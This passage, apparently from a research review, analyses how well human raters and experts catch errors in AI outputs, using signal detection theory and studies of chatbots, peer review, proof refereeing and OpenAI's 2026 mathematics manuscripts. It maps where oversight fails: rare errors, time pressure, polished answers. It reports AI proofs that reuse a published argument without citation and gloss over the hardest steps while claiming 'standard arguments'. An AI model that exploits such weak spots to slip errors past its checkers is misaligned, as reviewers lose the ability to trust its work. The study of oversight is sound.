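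Neither Engadget nor the main article gives the false alarm rate, and these figures mean little without it. Raters who approve 30% of wrong answers have a d′ of 1.8 if they approve 90% of correct ones, but only 0.1 if they approve 35%.

Zhou and colleagues describe their measure as how often a model gave an answer, people believed it, and it was wrong. This frequency can depend on the model as well as the raters. Suppose 20% of the answers to easy questions are wrong and raters accept all of those errors, while 80% of the answers to hard questions are wrong and raters accept a quarter of those errors. Accepted errors make up 20% of answers in both cases, so the curve is flat even though the hit rate, the share of errors that raters catch, rises from 0 to 75%. The combined figure is the one that matters to someone who relies on the model, but it does not reliably show how raters' own ability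 changes.

### Raters did not become more suspicious

Zhou and colleagues also report that people did not reject more answers as difficulty rose, although the models made more errors. This is some evidence that detection worsened, because rejections should have risen if raters' ability had stayed the same.

For example, suppose that raters reject 70% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones at every level of difficulty. Where 20% of answers are wrong, they reject 30% of all answers. Where 80% are wrong, they reject 60%. If their rejections instead stay at 30%, the hit rate or the false alarm rate, or both, must have fallen. Either they are losing the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, or they have become more willing to approve at the point where errors are most common. (If the finding refers only to rejections of wrong answers, the hit rate was simply flat.)

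A rater who expects more errors should need less evidence to reject an answer. In signal detection theory, the criterion that produces the most correct judgements is

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

where p is the share of answers that are wrong. For a rater with a d′ of 1, the best criterion is 1.39 if 20% of answers are wrong, which means a strong reluctance to reject, and −1.39 if 80% are wrong. In both cases the rater is right 81% of the time, compared with 69% at a neutral criterion.

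Most of that gain requires no skill at checking, since someone who approved every answer to an easy question and rejected every answer to a hard one would be right 80% of the time. This policy might protect a user who can do without an answer, but it would be useless as a training signal because it would reject good and bad answers to hard questions alike.

The raters seem to have had the information they needed to adjust. UPV's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* (2024), a news release from the Spanish university that led the study, reports that people can recognise difficult tasks but still frequently accept wrong results on them, even when they can say they are unsure. A later section covers the separate question of whether raters know when their own checking has failed.

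The models' behaviour made adjusting harder because they made mistakes even on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct answers at the lowest level of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues point out that if a model were wrong only beyond some level of difficulty, users could stop trusting it past that level. Newer models in the study also avoided fewer questions and gave wrong answers instead. This gave raters more to detect, since a plausible wrong answer is harder to recognise than a refusal.

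### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Zhou and colleagues attribute the better results for addition and anagrams to how easily people can generally verify the answers. The details of the five tasks suggest that how much effort a check takes matters as much as whether one exists.

Anagrams stay easy to check as they get harder to solve. People expect 97% of attempts to unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg" to fail, but someone who sees the answer "acknowledgements" can check it in less than a minute by crossing off the letters. A rater who only glances at the answer, however, will probably also approve the alternative spelling "acknowledgments", which leaves one "e" over.

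Addition has no such shortcut. Comparing the last digits or the length of the result exposes some errors, but a rater has to redo the sum to catch all of them. That takes a few seconds for 24427 + 7120 and several minutes for two numbers of 20 digits or more. Most adults can add long numbers, so a rater who accepts a wrong total for a long sum may have been unwilling to do the work rather than unable to.

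In text transformation tasks, the page contains everything the rater needs to check the answer. One example in the article asks for a list of a retired naval officer's prescribed drugs, based on a passage that says he takes pregabalin, etanercept and insulin aspart. The passage also mentions ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin, which he has to avoid, and metformin, which once caused a life-threatening reaction. A list that wrongly includes metformin looks complete, and a rater who searches the passage for each name will find them all. To notice the error, the rater has to read why the passage mentions each drug.

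People usually can't check the answer to a geography question without a map. One question asks for the largest city less than 98 km from Altea, on the Spanish coast. "Valencia" sounds right, but it is wrong because Valencia is about 100 km away. A rater who knows Spain well may find that answer more convincing than a rater who has never heard of either place.

In science, whether a quick check exists depends on the rater. One question in the study asks for the speed of light in a block of glass moving towards an observer at speed v, where the glass has refractive index n and light in a vacuum has speed 1. The options are (1 + nv)/(n + v), (1 − nv)/(n + v), 1 and (1 + nv)/(n − v). Setting n to 1 is equivalent to removing the glass, so the answer should be 1, which rules out the second and fourth options. Setting v to 0 stops the glass, so the answer should be 1/n, which rules out the third.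 A physics student can do this without deriving the formula, but someone who doesn't know what a refractive index is cannot, so the same question can lie within one rater's competence and far outside another's.

### What happens when raters solve the problem again

A rater who checks an answer by solving the problem again makes different mistakes from one who judges by appearance. Suppose the rater solves a share s of the problems correctly and rejects any answer that differs from their own. They will reject the correct answer to every problem they get wrong, so the false alarm rate is 1 − s. They accept a wrong answer only if they made the same mistake. If that happens in a share m of the problems they get wrong, the hit rate is 1 − m(1 − s). The table shows the results if m is 10%.

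| Problems the rater can solve | False alarm rate | Hit rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 99% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 95% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 90% | 91% | 0.1 |

In the last row, the rater rejects nearly everything and can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. But accepted errors rise only from 1% to 9%, so a researcher who plotted only those would conclude that detection was still excellent. If there are few possible answers, as in a multiple-choice test, two people will make the same mistake more often, and the hit rate will fall further.

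AI verifiers appear to fail in roughly this way. *Variation in Verification* (2025) sorts problems into four equal groups by difficulty and tests how well language models judge solutions to them. As the problems got harder, the models approved fewer of the correct solutions, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong solutions they rejected. The models often solved the problem themselves to compare answers, and their own answers were more often wrong on harder problems. In the hard group, 39.1% of their rejections of correct solutions involved such a mistake.

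Zhou and colleagues' raters do not fit this pattern. If they had re-solved every problem and failed more often on the hard ones, they would have rejected more answers as difficulty rose, but they did not. On many of the harder items, they seem to have stopped checking this way or never started.

A switch of this kind could produce a collapse even if ability declines gradually. For example, a rater might redo every sum of up to eight digits and catch 95% of the errors, but only look over longer sums and catch 30%. Their detection would drop by 65 points between eight digits and nine, although a nine-digit sum is barely harder. Other raters might stop redoing sums at five digits or at fifteen, so a group average could hide these drops. Recording how long each rater spent on each sum would help reveal them.

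### Judging by appearance

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) examined what raters judge an answer by when they do not check it. Three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat) in three rounds, without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. Two analysts rated the same answers and then studied the evaluators' scores and comments. All five were academics on the research team.

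The first round had ten questions about real events, such as which public health problem affected the 2024 Olympic Games. The second had seven everyday problems, such as what rights bus passengers have when their trip is delayed. The third had six questions designed to mislead, several of them about things that do not exist.

The evaluators tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality. On the bus question, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and LeChat wrote 386, but the analysts found that the extra length did not improve quality proportionally. References raised the evaluators' scores even when they were out of date, irrelevant or led nowhere. One evaluator complained that an answer was too brief to be "fully justified", although the analysts considered it clear and complete. Judging by appearance can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed errors.

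Oliveira and colleagues identify three habits that let errors through. The evaluators gave fluent answers the benefit of the doubt, filling gaps and smoothing over contradictions themselves. They looked for key terms, such as the name of the right country or institution, without checking whether the statements connecting them were true. They also became less likely to check an answer's details once it seemed generally useful.

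An answer about a fictitious UNESCO charter on AI education illustrates the first of these habits. Gemini correctly stated that the charter did not exist, but then listed changes that UNESCO had supposedly made. The analysts regarded the list as speculation, since without a new charter there was nothing to compare. None of the three evaluators reported a problem. The opening correction may have made the rest of the answer look more trustworthy.

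These habits can be sensible outside a test. When people have to do the research to write a well-organised answer with references, such answers are probably right more often than confused ones without references. These cues stop being useful when a system can write equally well with or without the facts, and they mislead raters if the wrong answers are more polished.

The evaluators also disagreed about what they were judging. When a chatbot planned a journey but did not give a train timetable, one evaluator gave it the lowest score for relevance and another a middling score, both mentioning the omission, while the third gave it the highest score without comment. Elsewhere they confused correctness with depth, and relevance with consistency. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the evaluators reduced a detailed form to a few overall impressions. Raters asked to score accuracy and style separately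 may therefore not judge them independently.

The study is too small to estimate how common any of this is, and it has no hit rates. Oliveira and colleagues also say that evaluators relied more on surface cues as tasks became denser, which would fit a gradual decline in checking. But they changed the questions and the evaluation form between rounds, and the evaluators may have become tired, so the trend can't be attributed to difficulty. The study gives a plausible account of what raters do after they stop checking, but not of the difficulty at which they stop.

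### Newer models and better-prepared raters

Zhou and colleagues' study is limited as evidence about current oversight. They acknowledge that most of their participants were not experts and that they did not test models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. Three outside researchers raised further doubts in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Andreas Kaltenbrunner doubted that many people use chatbots for anagrams, sums or geographical puzzles. Josep Curto noted that the study left out GPT-4o and o1 (OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering). Pablo Haya Coll tried some of the study's example questions on a preview of o1 and found that it did markedly better where GPT-4 had failed.

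UPV is less optimistic about the newer models. It says o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still failed on questions people consider easy, answered when they should have abstained, and responded differently to different wordings. Neither UPV's claims nor Haya Coll's trial involved people checking the newer models' answers.

Better models could still change the share of errors that people catch, even if people's ability stays the same, because the mix of errors would change. If a new model stopped making mistakes in easy sums, raters would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, although there would be fewer errors overall. The share caught could also rise. In Zhou and colleagues' data, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly at medium and high difficulty, which left a larger share of its errors on easy questions.

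*Justified or Just Convincing* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 undergraduates could judge a model's answers to competition mathematics problems. The students had all passed a test of mathematics and English reading. The 40 problems were of medium difficulty and came from a standard collection. Half were paired with a correct answer and half with a wrong one. Each student judged eight answers without any explanation and eight others with the model's reasoning. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% with it.

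If the students rejected answers about as readily as they approved them, those results correspond to a d′ of roughly 2.0 and 1.7. Each percentage is based on only 152 judgements, so the difference may be due to chance. Both are well above guessing, which supports the idea that people can detect errors reliably when they have a way to check. These students had shown that they could do mathematics, and they could test an answer by working out the problem.

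However, all 40 problems came from two neighbouring levels of difficulty, so the experiment cannot show where the students' detection would begin to fall, or how fast. By design, the raters were also well matched to the problems. The same students might do no better than Zhou and colleagues' participants on questions about cities near Akil.

Zhu and colleagues examined a wider range of tasks and models, but used AI judges instead of people. They tested seven models on two sets of mathematical problems and three sets of factual questions, and had three smaller language models judge the answers with the accompanying reasoning. To prevent a judge from scoring well by approving everything, they gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to answers that were easy and hard to judge without the reasoning. On this measure, the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest on all five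 sets, mostly because the judges had more trouble catching their errors.

The judges agreed with the undergraduates moderately well when both could see the reasoning. Cohen's kappa was 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That supports a guess that people would also find stronger models' errors harder to catch, but the comparison covers only the mathematics problems and a single band of difficulty. Zhu and colleagues had no human judgements for the factual questions.

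## How well do experts catch errors at the edge of their own field?

Medical reviewers, mathematicians and programmers missed many of the known errors that researchers gave them, even in familiar work. Few of these studies gave the same expert both easy and hard material, so they provide much less evidence about how detection changes as work approaches the limit of an expert's knowledge. Specialists could fail in the same way as novices but on harder work. Expertise could also change the pattern of failure, for instance by making detection fall more steeply as difficulty increases or by improving the best detection rate on easy items.

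### Errors planted in medical papers

Journals rely on peer review, in which researchers from the same field read a manuscript and advise the editor. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the medical journal BMJ had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the eight weaknesses on average. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to this number.

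Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a larger test in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* They sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. One group had face-to-face training, a second had a self-study package, and a third had no training. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). Training had only a slight effect.

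Some reviewers probably saw more errors than they reported, since someone who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list the rest. But this can't explain the whole shortfall, because the reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than the others. For example, each paper had a flaw in how it randomly assigned patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned this flaw, compared with under 40% of the others.

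These papers were clinical research of the kind that BMJ reviewers regularly judge, so the low hit rates show how reviewers perform within their competence. A hit rate that starts near 30% also cannot fall far. If a developer tested experts only on hard material and found that they caught 25% of errors, it would be wrong to conclude that difficulty had made them much worse at the task, since they might catch only about 30% in familiar material.

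The average also combines errors that many reviewers found with errors that few did. Schroter and colleagues warned editors not to assume that reviewers will detect most major errors, particularly those about the context of a study. A reviewer can spot a bad method of randomisation from the methods section alone, but must know the earlier research to notice that a paper misrepresents it.

### How students and mathematicians judge proofs

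Judging a proof can be hard even though a proof is supposed to be either valid or not. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, gave eight undergraduates four student-written arguments for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. At first, 46% of the undergraduates' judgements were correct, which is no better than chance. After they reread and discussed the arguments in an interview, 81% were correct. Nobody taught them new mathematics during the interview, so the low initial score reflected how they read the arguments as much as their ability.

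In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of undergraduates and mathematicians. Undergraduates spent proportionately more time on surface features, such as formulas. Mathematicians more often moved their eyes back and forth between consecutive lines, as one would expect from someone asking why each line follows from the last. Expertise may therefore change how a rater checks, which could alter the shape of the decline in error detection as well as where it begins.

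Experts also differ over what counts as an error. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who accepted it usually did not change their minds when shown a reason others gave for rejecting it.

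In signal detection terms, this looks like a difference in criterion. The mathematicians who accepted the argument could see the gap once someone pointed it out, but did not think it was serious enough to reject the argument. A study that scored them against the stricter standard would record missed errors, although their sensitivity may have been as good as anyone's. The calculus was well within the competence of everyone involved, so difficulty does not explain the disagreement.

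### Experts and non-experts on the same questions

GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023), shows the advantage of expertise more clearly. Specialists wrote the questions. Validators who had or were working towards a PhD in the same field got 65% right, or 74% excluding clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Skilled validators from other fields got 34% right, although they could search the web and spent more than 30 minutes on each question on average.

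Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. After correcting for guessing, the specialists knew the answer to about 53% of the questions and the non-specialists to about 12%.

These scores measure how well people answer questions. One can estimate how well they would check answers by assuming that they solve each question again and that their mistakes are spread evenly across the three wrong options.

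| Rater | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist (65% right) | 88% | 35% | 1.6 |
| Non-specialist (34% right) | 78% | 66% | 0.4 |

The hit rates differ by only 10 points, but the non-specialists have about a quarter of the specialists' sensitivity.

GPQA is weak evidence, however, about whether performance declines gradually or collapses. Rein and colleagues wanted questions that non-specialists could not answer, even with a search engine, so the collection leaves out the easier questions on which specialists and non-specialists might have performed similarly. A physicist answering a chemistry question may also be far beyond the edge of their competence, while gradual decline and collapse differ most just beyond that edge.

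### Mathematicians refereeing AI proofs

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests experts much closer to that edge. It gives AI systems research problems whose solutions have not yet been published, so the systems can't look them up. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four systems on ten problems and then recruited 30 referees, three with expertise in each problem. A technical fault left one system without a solution to one problem, so there were 39 solutions to judge.

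Each solution went to two or three referees, identified only by an animal name such as Ocelot or Badger. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June 2026 and graded each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. When a solution contained a mathematical error, the choice between minor and major revisions depended on whether the referee would need to check a competent mathematician's fix.

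Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, meaning one that was flawless or needed only minor revisions. Two more received a solution that needed major revisions, and no system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry.

Some errors were easy for a specialist to see. One system spent its whole answer to a computability theory problem trying to prove that no structure of a certain kind exists, when one does. Other faults took very specific knowledge to notice. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a published proof by the mathematician Richard Schwartz, and two did not cite his paper at all. One reused the paper's terms and even its labels B, T, D and H. A referee who had never read that paper might have praised the argument as original.

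Referees also raised unfounded doubts. In another solution to the geometry problem, one referee found a step unclear, but further analysis showed that it followed immediately from a formula in linear algebra textbooks. A referee who skipped that analysis might have recorded a gap.

Abouzaid and colleagues report a recurring complaint that the AI solutions covered the routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps. Some asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain the result. This affects how error detection declines. If a text offers the least help at the hardest step, where readers need it most, they have to reconstruct the step to check it. Checking then becomes about as hard as solving, so the gap between how well raters can check and how well they can solve shrinks where it is most useful.

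Kontorovich (2025) similarly argues in *The Shape of Math To Come* that, in research mathematics generally, verifying a paper may not be much easier than producing it. He says mathematicians normally judge how much to trust a paper from cues such as how well it handles special cases and whether it applies techniques in standard ways. If a single AI system produces a hundred papers a day in the same style, those cues no longer separate good papers from bad. An expert who relied on these cues would lose some sensitivity to errors even on problems no harder than before.

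### What the referees may have missed

The referee reports can't provide a hit rate for the referees, because they leave out any error that every referee missed, although one can estimate the number of such errors from how far the referees' findings overlap. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, turned the reports into a test for AI proof checkers. They kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed, of which 3 were correct, and recorded 24 errors in the other 13. The test can measure how many of those 24 errors a program finds.

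Barkallah and colleagues also collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected. An author presumably knows a proof better than any referee, so the person best placed to catch these errors missed them at least once. Because the collection contains only papers with errors, it does not show how common such errors are.

The rule for combining experts' verdicts also affects the result. In *RMA* (2026), a study of AI agents for mathematical research, at least three experts judged the solutions to each First Proof problem. For the first batch, a solution counted as correct only if all of them approved it, as incorrect only if all of them rejected it, and otherwise as inconclusive. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) credits Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia with six solutions from the same batch, but these needed approval from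 only a majority of assessors.

Suppose that each of three experts approves 30% of flawed proofs and 90% of sound ones, and that they err independently. If all three must approve a proof, about 3% of flawed proofs and 73% of sound ones pass. If a majority is enough, 22% of flawed proofs and 97% of sound ones pass. A reader who did not know which rule applied could mistake this gap for a difference in the experts' ability.

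The organisers later changed the scoring to account for the time experts spend checking wrong proofs that look right. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in the third batch, released in October 2026, a wrong solution could receive a negative score, while a blank page or an admittedly partial result scored zero on correctness.

### Errors in OpenAI's manuscripts

First Proof's referees each had a handful of short solutions to check. Mathematicians had far more to check after 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and claimed progress on 372 open problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Kontorovich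 had written a year earlier that a single misplaced minus sign deep in a long argument can invalidate the main result.

OpenAI had warned readers that the results were at different stages of verification and that some of the unverified ones might contain errors, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had one by late November. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims.

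Accounts differ about who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI discovered the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae's November article, citing *Scientific American*, credits experts. If the first account is right, the episode doesn't show how well outside mathematicians catch errors. Either way, someone found the error within a day, but only after publication.

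The clearest evidence that errors remained comes from Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They built OSVerify, an AI tool that searches a proof for possible errors and then tests whether each one is real. They ran it on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. They report that it found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, which OpenAI's internal models had overlooked and human experts confirmed. The papers' main conclusions survived revision.

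The claim comes from the tool's developers, who had an interest in the result and include Liu, whose notes repeat it. The finding can't be extended to all 722 manuscripts, because the 11 preprints, which Liu's notes trace to the October release, were not a random sample. They dealt with central problems and may well have been longer or more intricate than the rest. Still, a determined search found mistakes in all 11, while OpenAI had withdrawn or revised only 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) within days of releasing them. The number of errors found seems to depend heavily on how hard people look.

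Experts here only had to decide whether a suspected mistake was real, whereas referees also have to find the mistakes. Nie and colleagues argue that confirming errors is easier than finding them, and tested this on an AI model, gpt-oss-120b, using First Proof solutions. When the model judged whole solutions, it scored a random flawed one as more suspect than a random valid one 68% of the time (a d′ of about 0.7). When it judged one proposed error at a time, it separated serious errors from spurious or minor ones 90% of the time (a d′ of about 1.8). If the same is true of people, experts can confirm errors well beyond the point where they can find them.

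Nie and colleagues say that OSVerify found a mistake in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, in number theory, that human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed.

Mathematicians have complained that some of OpenAI's manuscripts are hard to check. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own specialty and thought only seven were relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof, Infobae reported in October. Melissa Lee of Monash University said that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. A rater who can't follow an argument leaves it unjudged rather than approving it by mistake, so the hit rate does not fall in the usual sense. A study that counted only completed judgements would therefore overestimate how well experts cope.

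According to Nie and colleagues' summary, Henry Cohn warned in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a September 2026 guest post on Terence Tao's blog, that releasing AI-generated solutions without verifying them can irresponsibly shift a great deal of work onto other researchers.

Formal proofs remove some of the checking, but people still have to confirm that the formal version matches the written one. According to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026), OpenAI published a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, on 8 September. The proof was one of the most closely watched of the year, but a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge did not show until 6 October, four weeks later, that the accompanying Lean code did not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a different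 solution.

### Programmers and known bugs

Code review is the everyday version of the same job, and it is easier to study because researchers can plant bugs and give the same code to many people. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1987) had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults in small programs by reading the code or by running two kinds of test. The professionals found more faults by reading than by testing. How many faults people found also depended on the type of program, which fits the idea that detection varies by domain.

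In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) came closer to measuring how difficulty affects the same person's performance. They had 50 people, mostly professional developers, review one small and two larger changes to a real program in which the researchers had planted extra bugs. Reviewers were significantly more effective on the small change. The same people reviewed both sizes, so differences in skill between reviewers can't explain the result.

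Two sizes are too few to show whether detection declines gradually or collapses, but one result suggests how a sharp drop might arise. People with a larger working memory (the ability to keep several things in mind at once) were moderately better at finding bugs that become visible only when the reader combines distant parts of the code. Working memory made almost no difference for other bugs. Detection of the first kind might therefore fall quickly once a bug involves more parts than a reviewer can keep in mind. This is a guess, because the experiment did not vary the number of parts.

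### Why expert data do not settle the shape

Unlike most studies of experts, First Proof has a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the ratings. Before the tests, its contributors recorded how long the problems had taken them or estimated how long they would take others.

| Problem | Contributors' estimate of the effort |
|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | About three or four hours |
| Computability theory | Several days |
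| Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student |
| Stochastic equations | Four to five weeks |
| Lattice theory | Four to five months, spread over several years |

Each problem had its own three referees, so plotting the referees' performance against this scale would compare ten different groups of people. If the lattice theorists missed more errors than the topologists, the cause could be a harder problem or differences between the referees. There is also no independent list of errors to compare their reports with.

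The scale is also unreliable, because the edge of a field is in a different place for each expert, even among specialists in the same subject. One referee remarked that an expert who knew certain recent papers could solve the computability problem in a few hours. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve his geometry problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might work on it for years.

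The existing evidence is consistent with expertise helping people catch errors in much harder material, as the GPQA results suggest, while their detection rate stays well below 100% when they read in the ordinary way. It does not favour either a gradual decline or a collapse, because reviewers of medical papers worked inside their field, GPQA's non-specialists worked far outside theirs, and the referees of AI proofs worked near the edge but without a known number of errors to find.

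A decisive study would give each expert proofs at several distances from their specialty, with errors planted in half of them. At two hours per proof, the 700 judgements needed to plot one rater's curve would take 1,400 hours, or about 35 working weeks, whereas First Proof's referees met for two days. Shorter items, such as single lemmas or small functions in a program, would make the study feasible, but they would remove the long chains of reasoning in which a small loss of reliability per step matters most.

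## Can time pressure, rarity or workload cause a collapse on their own?

Detection can fall steeply even when the errors are no harder to see. Reviewers of medical papers caught about 30% of planted errors in familiar work, so people also miss errors for reasons other than lack of knowledge. Time pressure, long hours of monitoring, rare errors and heavy workload can each lower the hit rate. The effect of rarity is the best measured. Studies of workload mostly show detection declining in proportion to the load, although some writers argue that it drops suddenly.

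### Less time for each item

People make more mistakes when they have to decide faster, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. In a simple model, each minute of checking adds an independent piece of evidence, so sensitivity (d′) grows with the square root of checking time. Suppose a rater with enough time has a d′ of 3 and keeps the false alarm rate at 10%.

| Time available | d′ | Hit rate |
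|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3.0 | 96% |
| Half | 2.1 | 80% |
| A quarter | 1.5 | 59% |
| An eighth | 1.1 | 41% |

The decline in this model is smooth, but some checks give no result until they are finished. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by hand takes several minutes, and a rater who has one minute to check the product can check little more than the first and last few digits. When raters depend on such a check, detection drops abruptly once they have too little time to finish it.

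Rayner, Schotter and colleagues concluded in *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (2016) that people who double or triple their normal reading speed of about 250 words per minute are unlikely to understand a text as well. At that normal speed, a 1,551-word chatbot answer takes about six minutes to read, so a rater who has two minutes must skim or skip most of it.

The closest field evidence comes from patent offices. Naito (2026, *Flow-by-Flow*) cites research on examiners who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid. Some of this could be a shift in criterion, but searching less also leaves examiners with less evidence, which should lower their sensitivity.

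### Long hours of watching

Detection falls when someone monitors for a long time, an effect called the vigilance decrement. In the classic experiment, reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948), observers watched a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and reported its occasional double steps. They missed about 15% in the first half hour and roughly a quarter in each later half hour. Most of the loss came early, and detection then stayed fairly level, well above chance.

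Later work separated sensitivity from the criterion for reporting a signal. In *Memory Load and Event Rate Control Sensitivity Decrements in Sustained Attention*, Parasuraman (1979) found that sensitivity fell over time when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In other tasks, observers mainly became more reluctant to report a signal. A rater who works quickly from memorised guidelines meets both conditions for a loss of sensitivity.

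However, vigilance experiments are only loosely comparable to rating AI answers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that these experiments use brief signals, whereas an image in medical screening stays visible until the expert moves on. An AI answer also stays visible, so a rater whose attention drifts can reread it if they notice the lapse.

Time pressure, rarity and workload may not cause a collapse on their own. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of displays. The researchers attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

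### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also decided much faster that no tool was there when tools were rare.

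Experts show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested mammography specialists on the same cancers in two settings. The trade-press report *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* says they missed 30% in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% when cancers were common. Since the cancers were the same, harder cases cannot explain the gap.

Detection may drop further when targets are rarer still. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports data from a game in which players look for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the rare ones may also have been less familiar or harder to recognise.

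None of these experiments asked people to check text. If the effect of rarity carries over to text, it should be strongest on tasks that AI systems do well, because errors are rarest there. Raters might then catch a smaller share of errors on easy tasks than on moderately hard ones, which would hide the effect of difficulty in a plot of hit rates.

### Does rarity change sensitivity or the criterion?

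On the available evidence, rarity mostly shifts the rater's criterion. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity typically lowers both hits and false alarms, which suggests that observers demand more evidence before reporting a target. Observers also give up sooner when they find nothing. This probably lowers sensitivity somewhat, because a rater who stops reading halfway has no evidence about the second half.

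A rater using the criterion that maximises correct judgements becomes more reluctant to object as flaws become rarer. For a d′ of 2.5, the formula given earlier for that criterion gives the following rates.

| Share of outputs that are flawed | Best criterion (c) | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 89% | 11% |
| 10% | 0.88 | 64% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 1.84 | 28% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 2.76 | 7% | 0.003% |

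This is a calculation, and the people in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment shifted much less. But it shows that a hit rate can fall from 89% to 7% with no loss of ability and no change in the errors.

Raters who can still see the flaws need recalibrating rather than training, so the developer should give them a reason to object more readily. Among 10,000 outputs of which 100 are flawed, the rater in the table would catch 89 flaws instead of 28 after moving from the best criterion back to a neutral one. The rater would also reject about 1,050 correct outputs instead of about 10, which is 17 extra false alarms for each extra flaw caught. The change is worthwhile if a missed flaw does more than 17 times as much harm as a false alarm.

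If raters stop looking too soon, they need more time or a second look. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses came from responding too quickly, and that people caught these mistakes when they could correct their last response. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) replied with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. Correction probably helps most when a target is obvious once someone looks at it, unlike a subtle error in a proof.

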